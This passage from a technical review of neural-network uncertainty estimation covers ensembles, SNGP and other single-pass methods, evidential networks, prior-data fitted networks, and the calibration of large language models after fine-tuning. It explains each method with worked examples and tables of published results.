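These tests used shifts that keep the original labels, such as new photographs of the same ten classes, so they provide little evidence about objects from unknown classes. Abe and colleagues also accept that ensembling reliably improves a network, and that training one larger network to match an ensemble is not always easy.

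Disagreement played a larger role in a regression study. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that predict Californian house prices on homes with more extreme features than those in the training set. The variance from disagreement in a deep ensemble rose from 0.001 on ordinary test data to 0.386 on these homes, while the average variance predicted by its members rose only from 0.010 to 0.031. The ensemble's mean squared error was about 0.03, so its total variance was much too large on average. A single network's average variance was too small, at 0.044 compared with a mean squared error of about 0.29. These averages may depend heavily on a few extreme homes, because the single network's prediction intervals were still the best calibrated overall. The study did not compare inputs with equal member uncertainty,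 so it does not directly contradict the image results.

### Cheaper ensembles

Several methods try to get an ensemble from one training run. Snapshot ensembles raise and lower the learning rate in cycles and save the network at the end of each cycle. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to the weights from late in training, then samples networks from it. Both shorten training, but each saved or sampled network still needs its own forward pass at prediction time.

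Fort and colleagues' results suggest that networks drawn from one SWAG run will vary less than separately trained ones. In their comparison, networks drawn from Gaussians similar to SWAG's disagreed less than networks trained from separate starts, as did networks from a sampler with a cyclical learning rate. Wilson and Izmailov combined several SWAG runs into a method called MultiSWAG. It takes about as long to train as a deep ensemble and gave a better NLL on heavily blurred images, but they drew 20 networks from each run, which makes predictions much slower.

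BatchEnsemble, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2020, shares most of the weights. Each layer has one weight matrix W, and member i multiplies it entry by entry with a matrix built from two short vectors:

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights, while BatchEnsemble with four members needs 1,008,000. Its members can also run together in one batch.

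*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compares BatchEnsemble with other methods on CIFAR-10. The last two columns come from testing the same networks on SVHN.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | AUROC | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 94.1% | 0.237 | 0.034 | 0.893 | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 0.032 | 0.888 | 0.010 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.210 | 0.021 | 0.884 | 0.122 |
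| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.007 | 0.924 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble behaved almost exactly like a single network. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, its four members had nearly identical weights and almost never predicted different classes, even on unfamiliar images.

Wen and colleagues had reported much better results. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale, because the earlier experiments used larger networks and trained them three to five times as long. The type of data may matter too. Blørstad and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles overall on tabular data and time series. On the shifted house prices, BatchEnsemble's disagreement was 0.073, about a fifth of the deep ensemble's. The deep ensemble had greatly overestimated its error there, so the smaller figure was more accurate.

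### Graph networks whose members agree

Separately trained networks can also fail to disagree. A graph neural network makes predictions for the nodes of a network, such as points on a road map, by repeatedly combining each node's values with those of its neighbours. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets. In one, the task was to estimate traffic speeds at unmeasured points on a road network:

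| Method | NLL | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Same Gaussian forecast everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant forecast, but its variances were so small that its NLL was much worse. On average, the GP gave the true speeds about four times the probability density that the ensemble did, and its uncertainty was higher away from the measured points. This task suits a GP because speeds change smoothly along roads and the nodes have no other informative features that a network could use.

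The ensembles did slightly better on the other datasets, typically raising the likelihood of the test data by under 1% in classification and about 5% in regression, compared with around 20% in well-known image experiments. Most of the regression gain came from more accurate mean predictions. Combining the ensemble's mean with the variance of one randomly chosen member gave nearly the same negative log-likelihood as the full ensemble on two of three datasets.

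Distribution shift did not make the ensembles more useful. On two datasets, Vieira and colleagues trained on nodes with sparsely connected neighbourhoods and tested on nodes with densely connected ones. Accuracy fell, but the ensemble's gain in likelihood over a single network stayed below 3%. They tested the GP only on the road data, so its advantage under this kind of shift is unknown.

Their explanation is that combining neighbours' values makes predictions smooth across the graph. Consider an unlabelled node between two labelled ones with values 0 and 2. If a network fits both labels and predicts z in the middle, the squared differences along the two connections add up to

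z² + (2 − z)²

This sum is 2 + 2d² when z is 1 + d, so it is smallest, at 2, when z is 1. If the networks are smooth enough that the sum averages at most 2.5, then d² averages at most 0.25, and the standard deviation of their predictions at that node is at most 0.5. Vieira and colleagues prove a general version of this bound, which allows more disagreement at nodes that are poorly connected to labelled ones.

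The members computed nearly the same function with different weights, since averaging their weights into one network generally made predictions worse than a single member's. Useful uncertainty is still possible despite smoothness, as the Bayesian graph network did much better than the ensemble on the road data. But separate random starts do not guarantee disagreement, and an ensemble's low disagreement is weak evidence that its prediction is right.

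## Uncertainty from a single forward pass

Single-pass methods estimate uncertainty with one forward pass per prediction, whereas ensembles and most Bayesian neural networks need several. Some compare an input's features with those of the training data, usually through a Gaussian process or another distance-based output. Others train a network to output its uncertainty directly.

### Deep kernel learning

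A kernel can compare a network's features instead of the raw inputs. If a network g turns each input into a short list of features, and k₀ is a standard kernel such as the squared-exponential, then

k(x, x′) = k₀(g(x), g(x′))

is also a valid kernel. An image of a line and a shifted copy can then have a covariance near 1, provided the network gives them similar features. Wilson and colleagues named this approach deep kernel learning in 2016. The network's weights become parameters of the kernel, and training adjusts them together with the length scale and noise variance to maximise the marginal likelihood. Large datasets require an approximation such as inducing points, because an exact GP would take too long.

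Deep kernels trained by maximizing the marginal likelihood can overfit, even though its complexity term was supposed to prevent this. The marginal likelihood usually works well for choosing a few parameters. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) trained a deep kernel on 200 noisy points from a GP with a squared-exponential kernel. The fit was jagged and extrapolated wildly. An ordinary network with the same feature layers, trained on squared error, overfitted much less.

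The cause lies in the marginal likelihood itself. Write the covariance of the n observations as s²C, where s² is the signal variance and C depends on the other parameters. Up to a constant, the log marginal likelihood is

−yᵀC⁻¹y / 2s² − (n/2) log s² − ½ log det C

Setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero gives s² = yᵀC⁻¹y / n. The first term, which measures the fit to the data, then equals −n/2 for any kernel. For 200 points it is −100, and the training runs settled near that value. Kernels can then differ only in the other two terms, and the easiest way to improve these is to make det C small by correlating the points. The determinant falls towards zero as the correlations approach 1, as it did for the two equal targets in the section on how a GP computes its variance.

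A kernel with one length scale can correlate almost all the points only by making every function flat, which usually spoils the fit. A network is flexible enough to correlate them and still fit them. In the 200-point example, the learned correlations were close to 1 everywhere.

Training on small random batches reduces the problem, because the noise it adds limits overfitting. Ober and colleagues tested this by predicting people's ages from face photographs, using a trained network that they trained further, jointly with a GP output. Raising the batch size from 100 to 200 improved the training objective, a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, from 1.03 to 1.43 per image. But the NLL on test images rose from 4.7 to 10.4. The GP output still helped, since the ordinary network had an NLL of about 49.

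Averaging over the network's weights, instead of optimising them, largely removed the overfitting. With Langevin sampling, the NLL on the faces fell to −0.42 for the deep kernel and −0.39 for the ordinary network, so the GP contributed little. It contributed more on CIFAR-10, where the NLL was 1.11 for the deep kernel and 1.89 for the ordinary network. However, averaging requires a pass through the network for each weight sample, so the method loses its main advantage.

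### Feature collapse

A GP on learned features measures only the distances between features, so its variance stays low if the network discards whatever makes an input unusual.

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) call this feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. They illustrate it with two inputs, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The label depends only on the sign of the first input, apart from occasional noise. A network can therefore classify as well as possible while ignoring the second input, and it then gives the points (1, 0) and (1, 1000) the same features. Suppose a GP has a prior variance of 1 and has observed (1, 0) with noise variance 0.01. Its variance at (1, 1000) is 0.01 if it uses only the first input and 1 if it uses both.

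A network is sometimes right to ignore the second input. An extreme medical reading should raise a model's uncertainty about a patient, but the surface temperature of a distant planet should not. If neither quantity affects the training labels, a model cannot learn this difference from them. Preventing feature collapse therefore requires an assumption about which input changes matter, and it can reduce accuracy by forcing the network to represent irrelevant ones.

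### SNGP

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) limits feature collapse in the hidden layers and then applies a GP to the features. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*.

It relies on residual layers, which add a correction to their input:

h(x) = x + r(x)

Suppose the correction r never changes by more than α times the distance between two inputs, with α below 1. The triangle inequality then gives

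(1 − α)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − x′‖

so the layer cannot map two different inputs to the same point. The bounds multiply from layer to layer. After ten layers with α = 0.1, distances are between 0.35 and 2.6 times their original size. With α = 0.5 the range is 0.001 to 58, which still rules out exact collapse but allows something very close to it.

Spectral normalisation enforces the limit on r. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU never increases distances. After each training step, SNGP estimates the norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction of greatest stretch. If the estimate exceeds a chosen bound c, SNGP scales the whole matrix down to bring the estimate to c. If c is 0.9, a matrix with norm 3 has all its weights multiplied by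 0.3. Users can tune c, but the lower bound on distances is positive only if c is below 1.

For images, the formal guarantee applies to distances between pixel values, which are a poor measure of similarity, as shown earlier. A network that strictly satisfied it could not give a line and its shifted copy the same features, although this kind of invariance helps make convolutional networks accurate. Liu and colleagues argue that the two bounds together usually preserve more meaningful distances, because the upper bound discourages sensitivity to small pixel changes and the lower bound discourages ignoring real differences.

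The output layer approximates a GP with a squared-exponential kernel. It turns the hidden features h into m random features,

φ(h) = √(2/m) cos(Wh + b)

where W has fixed standard Gaussian entries and each entry of b is uniform between 0 and 2π. For one random feature, the product for two inputs is

2 cos(w·h + b) cos(w·h′ + b) = cos(w·(h − h′)) + cos(w·(h + h′) + 2b)

Averaging over b makes the second term zero, and averaging the first term over w gives exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), the squared-exponential kernel. With 1,024 random features, the error for two distant points is typically about 0.03.

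Each logit is now a weighted sum of the random features, with a Gaussian prior of variance 1 on each weight. This is Bayesian linear regression with a classification likelihood, so SNGP uses a Laplace approximation for these output weights alone. For one class, the posterior covariance and the variance of the logit are

S = (I + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ)⁻¹

variance = φ(h\*)ᵀ S φ(h\*)

where pᵢ is the fitted probability of that class for training example i. The matrix has 1,024 rows however many training examples there are, and one pass through the data is enough to compute it.

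Suppose 1,000 training images have the same features as a new image, and the fitted probability is 0.9 for each. These images reduce the variance of the new image's logit from 1 to 1/(1 + 1,000 × 0.09) = 0.011. If the new image's random features are perpendicular to those of all the training images, the variance stays at 1 and the mean logit is zero. SNGP then averages the softmax over the Gaussian logits, which takes a few random draws at the output but no further passes through the network.

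Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with an ensemble of ten networks on CIFAR-10. The table also includes versions of SNGP with only one of the two changes. AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures detection as AUROC does, but it depends on the proportions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, corrupted images | AUPR, SVHN | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
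| One network | 96.0% | 0.023 | 0.153 | 0.781 | 3.9 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 96.0% | 0.025 | 0.178 | 0.974 | 5.2 |
| GP output only | 95.9% | 0.029 | 0.175 | 0.976 | 5.6 |
| SNGP | 95.9% | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.990 | 6.3 |
| Ensemble of ten | 96.6% | 0.010 | 0.087 | 0.964 | 38.1 |

Either change alone greatly improved detection but slightly worsened calibration on corrupted images. Together they nearly matched the ensemble's calibration on those images and took about a sixth of its prediction time. The detection scores came from a measure based on the size of the logits, which had worked better, so they are only indirect evidence about the GP variance.

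SNGP also worked on text. Liu and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to match requests to 150 services, then tested whether it could recognise requests that none of the services covered. SNGP had an AUPR of 0.88, compared with 0.86 for the ensemble and 0.76 for one ordinary network. Liu and colleagues treat distance awareness as necessary for good uncertainty, both in the original paper and in a longer version, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022). The section on uncertainty away from the data examines this claim.

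### DUQ, DUE and DDU

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), proposed by van Amersfoort and colleagues, gives each class a centre in feature space. It scores a class by exp(−d²/2σ²), where d² is the average squared difference between the input's features and the centre, and predicts the class with the highest score. With σ = 0.1, a d² of 0.01 gives a score of 0.61 and a d² of 0.09 gives 0.01. If every score is low, the input resembles no known class. To discourage collapse, training penalises the network when the gradient of the summed scores with respect to the input has a length other than 1. This penalty raised the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN from 0.861 to 0.927, close to the 0.933 of five ensembled networks, but reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 93.2%. Training DUQ took about as long as training the whole ensemble.

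The penalty has no effect in directions perpendicular to the gradient, so collapse is still possible in theory, as van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge. It also makes larger networks hard to train. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ did not reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet until spectral normalisation replaced the penalty. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) instead uses a network whose architecture guarantees both distance bounds. DUQ can still be useful on smaller problems. In a benchmark in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), it did almost as well as ensembles at choosing which CIFAR-10 images to label.

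Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE; van Amersfoort and colleagues, 2021) combines deep kernel learning with the spectral normalisation and residual layers of SNGP, but uses inducing points in feature space instead of random features. A classifier's features form clusters, so a few inducing points can summarise them, and ten can be enough for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. DUE also works for regression. It trains the features through a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, so it risks the overfitting described above. Ober and colleagues note that regularising the network, as DUE and SNGP do, is meant to reduce such problems but adds settings to tune.

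Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), from Mukhoti and colleagues, leaves the softmax output unchanged. It trains a classifier with residual layers and spectral normalisation, then fits one Gaussian to the features of each class. Low density under these Gaussians indicates epistemic uncertainty, and high softmax entropy indicates aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose there is one feature and two equally common classes, with means of −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At a feature value of 6, the class with mean 2 has a probability of almost 1, but the density is about 10⁻¹⁴ of its peak. In the 2022 tests of DUQ, DDU was more stable to train. Its AUROC for separating CIFAR-100 from SVHN was 0.896, compared with 0.829 for an ensemble.

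Gillis and Trappenberg rate all three methods highly at detecting unfamiliar inputs. A 2022 study of single-pass methods by Postels and colleagues also found that they detect such inputs well and scale to realistic vision tasks, but that they are poorly calibrated under distribution shift. The study increased the shift gradually and included tasks where the network labels every pixel. SNGP's low ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images suggests that poor calibration is avoidable, but those images are small photographs. DDU shows why a method can detect unfamiliar inputs well and still be poorly calibrated. Its density ranks inputs by familiarity but is not a probability of being right, and the softmax probabilities that users act on come from an ordinary classifier.

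### Lung cancer slides

Pathologists distinguish two common types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, from images of tissue slides. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Biomedical Engineering*) describes TRUECAM, a system for this task that uses SNGP. TRUECAM also discards small regions of a slide, called tiles, that lack the distinctive features of either type. It uses conformal prediction, explained in a later section, to return a set of possible labels instead of one. If the set contains both types, a pathologist has to decide.

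Without the system's other two parts, SNGP raised a convolutional network's per-patient accuracy from 84.3% to 87.5%. It took almost the same time as the original network and was five times faster than Monte Carlo dropout with five passes. The complete system, with a target of 95% coverage, reduced the number of misclassified patients from 14 to fewer than 4, but much of this reduction came from leaving about 15 patients undecided.

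Zhang and colleagues also tested detection on 218 slides of non-cancerous lung tissue, for which both labels are wrong. The GP variance gave an AUROC of 0.910, and a score based on the class probabilities gave 0.960. Catching 98% of the non-cancerous slides meant also rejecting 13% of the cancer slides. The variance outperformed the probabilities when the system used features from two large pathology models, UNI and CONCH, with AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.993 compared with 0.967 and 0.854. SNGP's variance can therefore work very well for detection, but its performance depends on the features the system uses. All of these tests used stored slides, and the system has not yet been tested with pathologists reviewing the cases it leaves undecided.

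### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs a distribution over class probabilities. For two classes it outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which define a beta distribution for the probability of class 1. The mean is a/(a + b), and the variance is

mean × (1 − mean) / (a + b + 1)

The sum a + b acts like a count of observations. Outputs of a = 7 and b = 3 give a mean of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.14, while a = 700 and b = 300 give the same mean with a standard deviation of 0.014. With more than two classes, the network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, the corresponding distribution over several probabilities. Sensoy and colleagues introduced this form of evidential deep learning in 2018.

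In 2022 Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman proved that common losses of this kind do not reward a network for reporting its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. The softmax output has the same problem, as described in the section on point estimates. The average loss depends only on the proportion of patients who have a disease, so the best output is the same whether 7 of 10 patients have it or 700 of 1,000.

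What the network reports instead depends on the loss. If the loss uses only the mean, every pair of outputs with a mean of 0.7 does equally well, so the data do not determine a + b at all. If the loss is the squared error averaged over the beta distribution, an output with mean 0.7 has an expected loss of

0.21 + 0.21 / (a + b + 1)

This is 0.229 for a + b = 10 and 0.210 for a + b = 1,000. It keeps falling as a + b grows, so the best output expresses certainty about the probability even with data from ten patients. Most evidential methods add a penalty that prevents this, but the strength of the penalty then determines the spread. Because a network shares its weights between inputs, its output may still be less certain where data are scarce, but the loss doesn't require this.

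The argument does not apply to posterior networks, which Charpentier and colleagues introduced in 2020, because they explicitly include the amount of data. They estimate the density of each class in feature space and multiply it by the number of training examples in that class. The resulting count is lower where training data is sparse. Like DDU, posterior networks therefore depend on good features.

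The benchmark by Hofman and colleagues tested both methods on ImageNet. They did worse than a single ordinary network at deciding which images not to classify, and were among the worst methods at detecting unfamiliar images. For the 2018 method, these results agree with the theoretical criticism. That criticism does not apply in the same way to posterior networks, and the density estimate is a more likely cause of their poor results.

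### Epinets

An epinet is a small network attached to a larger one. Osband and colleagues designed it to represent many different predictions with little extra computation. It receives the large network's features and a random vector z, and adds a correction to the large network's prediction. Each value of z acts as one ensemble member. The large network runs once, and only the epinet has to run again for each z.

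The correction has a fixed random part and a trained part. Training fits the total prediction to the data for every z, so the trained part learns to cancel the fixed part at the training inputs, but it may not cancel it elsewhere.

Take the two training points at inputs 0 and 1 again, and suppose the base network has learned the line y = x. Let z be a single standard Gaussian number, with a fixed part of zx² and a trained part of z(a + bx). The correction vanishes at both inputs only if a = 0 and b = −1, which leaves

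z x(x − 1)

The predictions therefore vary across the same functions from the section on point estimates that fitted both points. The standard deviation of the predictions is zero at the training inputs, 0.25 at input 0.5 and 20 at input 5.

Osband and colleagues judged epinets mainly on joint predictions, which assign a probability to the labels of several inputs together. Scoring these predictions favors models that capture how their errors at similar inputs are likely to coincide. On this measure, epinets outperformed ensembles of a hundred or more networks with far less computation. The absolute size of the uncertainty is still partly a choice, since doubling the fixed part in the example would double every standard deviation. An epinet that receives only the large network's features also inherits any feature collapse in them.

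### Networks trained on simulated datasets

Müller and colleagues introduced prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) in 2021. A PFN learns to carry out Bayesian prediction. It takes a whole training set and a new input, and outputs a predictive distribution for the new input's label. The network is a transformer, so it can take in datasets of different sizes.

Training uses simulated datasets. Each step draws a function from a prior, generates a dataset from it, hides one label and trains the network to predict that label from the rest of the data. The loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the hidden label. Because this is a proper scoring rule, the best output is the true distribution of the hidden label given the visible data, which is the posterior predictive.

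The coins from the first section show why. If we simulate a million cases, each time drawing one of the three types of coin and tossing it four times, about 215,000 cases start with three heads, and in about 158,000 of these the fourth toss is also heads. A network that predicts the fourth toss from the first three therefore does best by giving heads a probability of 158/215 ≈ 0.73 after three heads. This is the posterior predictive probability, and the network can output it without calculating a posterior over the types of coin.

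A PFN can imitate a Gaussian process in the same way. If the simulated functions come from a GP with length scale 1, signal variance 1 and noise variance 0.01, the network should predict a Gaussian with mean 0.55 and variance 0.046 at input 0.5 in the two-point example. Müller and colleagues found that trained networks matched exact GP predictions almost perfectly. If the simulator instead draws a new length scale for every dataset, the network learns to average over length scales, which a GP fitted by marginal likelihood does not do. On several problems of this kind, which have no exact formula, PFNs were more than 200 times faster than existing approximations.

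TabPFN applies this method to tables of data. Hollmann and colleagues trained the first version in 2022 on artificial tables generated from random networks of cause and effect. It classified tables of up to about 1,000 rows in one forward pass, without being trained on them. The second version, published in *Nature* in January 2025, added regression and handled up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. TabPFN-2.5, from November 2025, raised these limits to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns.

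Training does most of the computation once, in advance, but the predictions still depend on the prior. If a real coin lands heads 95% of the time, a network that has learned the exact Bayesian answer for the three coin types will never give heads a probability above 0.8, however many tosses it sees. The network may also fail to approximate the Bayesian answer when a dataset is unlike any in the simulations. A PFN returns the total uncertainty about the next label, so separating out the epistemic part takes additional work.

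## Uncertainty in large language models

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax output gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. These probabilities come from a point estimate of the weights, so they do not reflect what other weights that fit the training text would have predicted.

An ensemble estimates uncertainty by comparing the predictions of several networks, but each large language model in it would need its own pretraining, the long first stage in which a network starts from random weights and learns to predict a huge body of text. Few organisations can afford to pretrain a large model five times. Researchers therefore usually take one pretrained model and either measure confidence from its outputs or vary a small part of its weights.

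The probability of a token also differs from the probability of an answer. A model asked for the capital of France might start with "Paris" half the time and with "It's" the other half. The entropy of the first token is 0.69 nats, although every answer means the same thing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes token probabilities from confidence stated in words and from behaviour such as hedging. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly calibrated on another.

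### Calibration after pretraining

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured language models' confidence in whole answers. They drew 50 answers to each question from the model's probabilities and grouped them by meaning. The confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, so if 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7. In more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered trivia and mathematics questions directly. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

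This is surprising, because pretraining scores only the next token. The explanation extends Błasiok and colleagues' argument about smooth corrections. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a group of questions but gets only 60% right. Lowering the probability of every wording of its leading answer would reduce the loss, so successful training should already have done this. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated on whole answers exactly when no correction of this kind would help. They have only partial proofs that training finds these corrections. Training should find them when the network can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, because the network has to adjust the probabilities from the first token.

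Written reasoning breaks this condition, because the answer depends on steps that the model has not yet generated. Pretrained models that reasoned through school mathematics problems were underconfident. The most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the others.

### Calibration after further training

Developers train a pretrained model further to make it follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning uses example answers and the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, which is a proper scoring rule. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. It rewards the model for widening the gap between their log probabilities, relative to the gap before this training. If m is the scaled change in the gap, the loss is

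log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

This is 0.127 at m = 2 and 0.018 at m = 4, and it keeps falling as m grows. It gives no reason to stop at the probability that the answer is right.

Experimental results are consistent with this difference between the losses. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the DPO version of a 7-billion-parameter model was significantly miscalibrated, while the pretrained and supervised versions of the same model were better calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same difference between supervised fine-tuning and DPO on a smaller model, with both methods using the same data.

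Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested five pretrained models and their instruction-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions:

| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, instruction-trained | ECE, pretrained | ECE, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% | 41.6% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% | 37.9% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 45.6% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
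| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% | 47.6% | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% | 43.4% | 0.066 | 0.371 |

Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence were 10 to 35 times as common in the instruction-trained models as in the pretrained ones. The exact ratios are uncertain because the paper gives different error counts for the same models in different places. Its confidence measure, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, also gives wordy answers higher scores. For example, an answer with one token of probability 0.5 followed by nine certain tokens scores 0.93. But when both kinds of model received the same plain prompts, the instruction-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors.

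When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that a model had got wrong with high confidence, 68% of the errors recurred unchanged, so repeated sampling did not expose most of them. The entropy over the meanings of sampled answers separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 for pretrained models but only 0.51, close to chance, for instruction-trained ones. Limiting how far direct preference optimization (DPO) could widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers removed up to 35% of the confident errors that standard DPO produced.

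Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has a similar effect. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so a guess with a 10% chance of being correct has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that this training raised an 8-billion-weight model's average confidence on competition mathematics, and that the paper's measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

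A different reward can correct this. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model states a confidence q with each answer, and the reward includes a Brier score for q. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals the probability p that its answer is right, and the reward is then p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. In the experiments, this reward substantially improved calibration while accuracy stayed high, including on tasks outside the training data.

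Developers publish little about the calibration of the newest models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the GPT-4 report had included some. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The probabilities were numerically miscalibrated but "directionally correct", which made them somewhat useful for choosing which problems to try first, though not as success rates.

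### Bayesian methods for adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes fine-tuning affordable by freezing the pretrained weights and learning a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the adapted layer uses

W + BA

where B has only a few columns and A has equally few rows. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, meaning eight columns in B and eight rows in A, the adapter has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Methods that are too expensive for the whole network become practical for the adapter.

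Laplace-LoRA, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the Laplace approximation to an adapter after ordinary fine-tuning. It uses Kronecker-factored curvature and makes predictions with the linearised network. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, it made a fine-tuned Llama 2 model much less overconfident with little change in accuracy. Calibration also improved on questions from datasets not used for fine-tuning.

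Variational methods learn the spread of the adapter weights during fine-tuning instead of estimating it afterwards. BLoB, from 2024, does this by adapting Bayes by Backprop, and other researchers have replaced the usual optimiser with IVON. Both approaches gave better calibration than ordinary fine-tuning.

A LoRA ensemble trains several adapters on one frozen model, each from a different random initialization. Five adapters of the size above add 2% to the layer's weights, but each needs its own forward pass at prediction time. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph found in 2023 that such ensembles improved accuracy and uncertainty estimates. In 2026, Mühlematter and colleagues reported good diversity and calibration on classification tasks.

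All these methods treat the pretrained weights as known, which leaves out part of the uncertainty, as fixing the intercept did for the straight line. The omission may matter more in a language model, because most of what it has learned is in the frozen weights. If those weights contain a false association that fine-tuning does not correct, every adapted model will share it.

### Visible and shared error

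Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measure how much of a language model's error an ensemble can reveal. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because text is not fully predictable. They call this minimum the irreducible loss, E, and treat the rest, the reducible loss, as the model's epistemic uncertainty. For a calibrated model, this reducible loss equals the information about the next token that the context contains but the model misses.

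To combine the members, they average the log probabilities and rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. The members' average reducible loss then splits into two parts:

average member loss − E = (average member loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − E)

The first bracketed term is observable because it depends only on how the members' predictions differ, and it is zero if they all agree. The second is the error that remains after averaging, which can't be determined from their disagreement.

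Suppose only two tokens are possible and the true probability of the first is 0.9. The table compares two pairs of models, with losses in natural-log units:

| Members' probabilities for the first token | Average reducible loss | Visible part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.1315 | 0.0246 | 0.1069 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.1163 | 0.0000 | 0.1163 |

The pairs have similar errors, but the second pair shows no disagreement. A Bayesian posterior has the same limitation. If no setting of the weights can represent the true function, disagreement between the settings does not reflect the resulting loss.

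Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the visible part in 72 groups of public models and in small character-level models that they trained themselves. Most of the text came from web pages collected in August 2026, to limit overlap with the training data. Disagreement fell slowly with the number of weights N, in proportion to

N⁻ᵞ, with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20

Models with ten times as many weights disagreed 17% to 37% less. The mutual information used for ordinary ensembles followed a similar trend. The error common to the models fell faster, with exponents between 0.17 and 0.33, so disagreement made up a larger fraction of the total error as that total shrank.

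The size of that share depends on E, which nobody can measure directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate it at 0.317 per byte of text, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The upper limit is the lowest loss that any model they tested had reached. Their measurements for one family, Delphi, give these visible shares:

| Assumed irreducible loss | 447 million weights | 9.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
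| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

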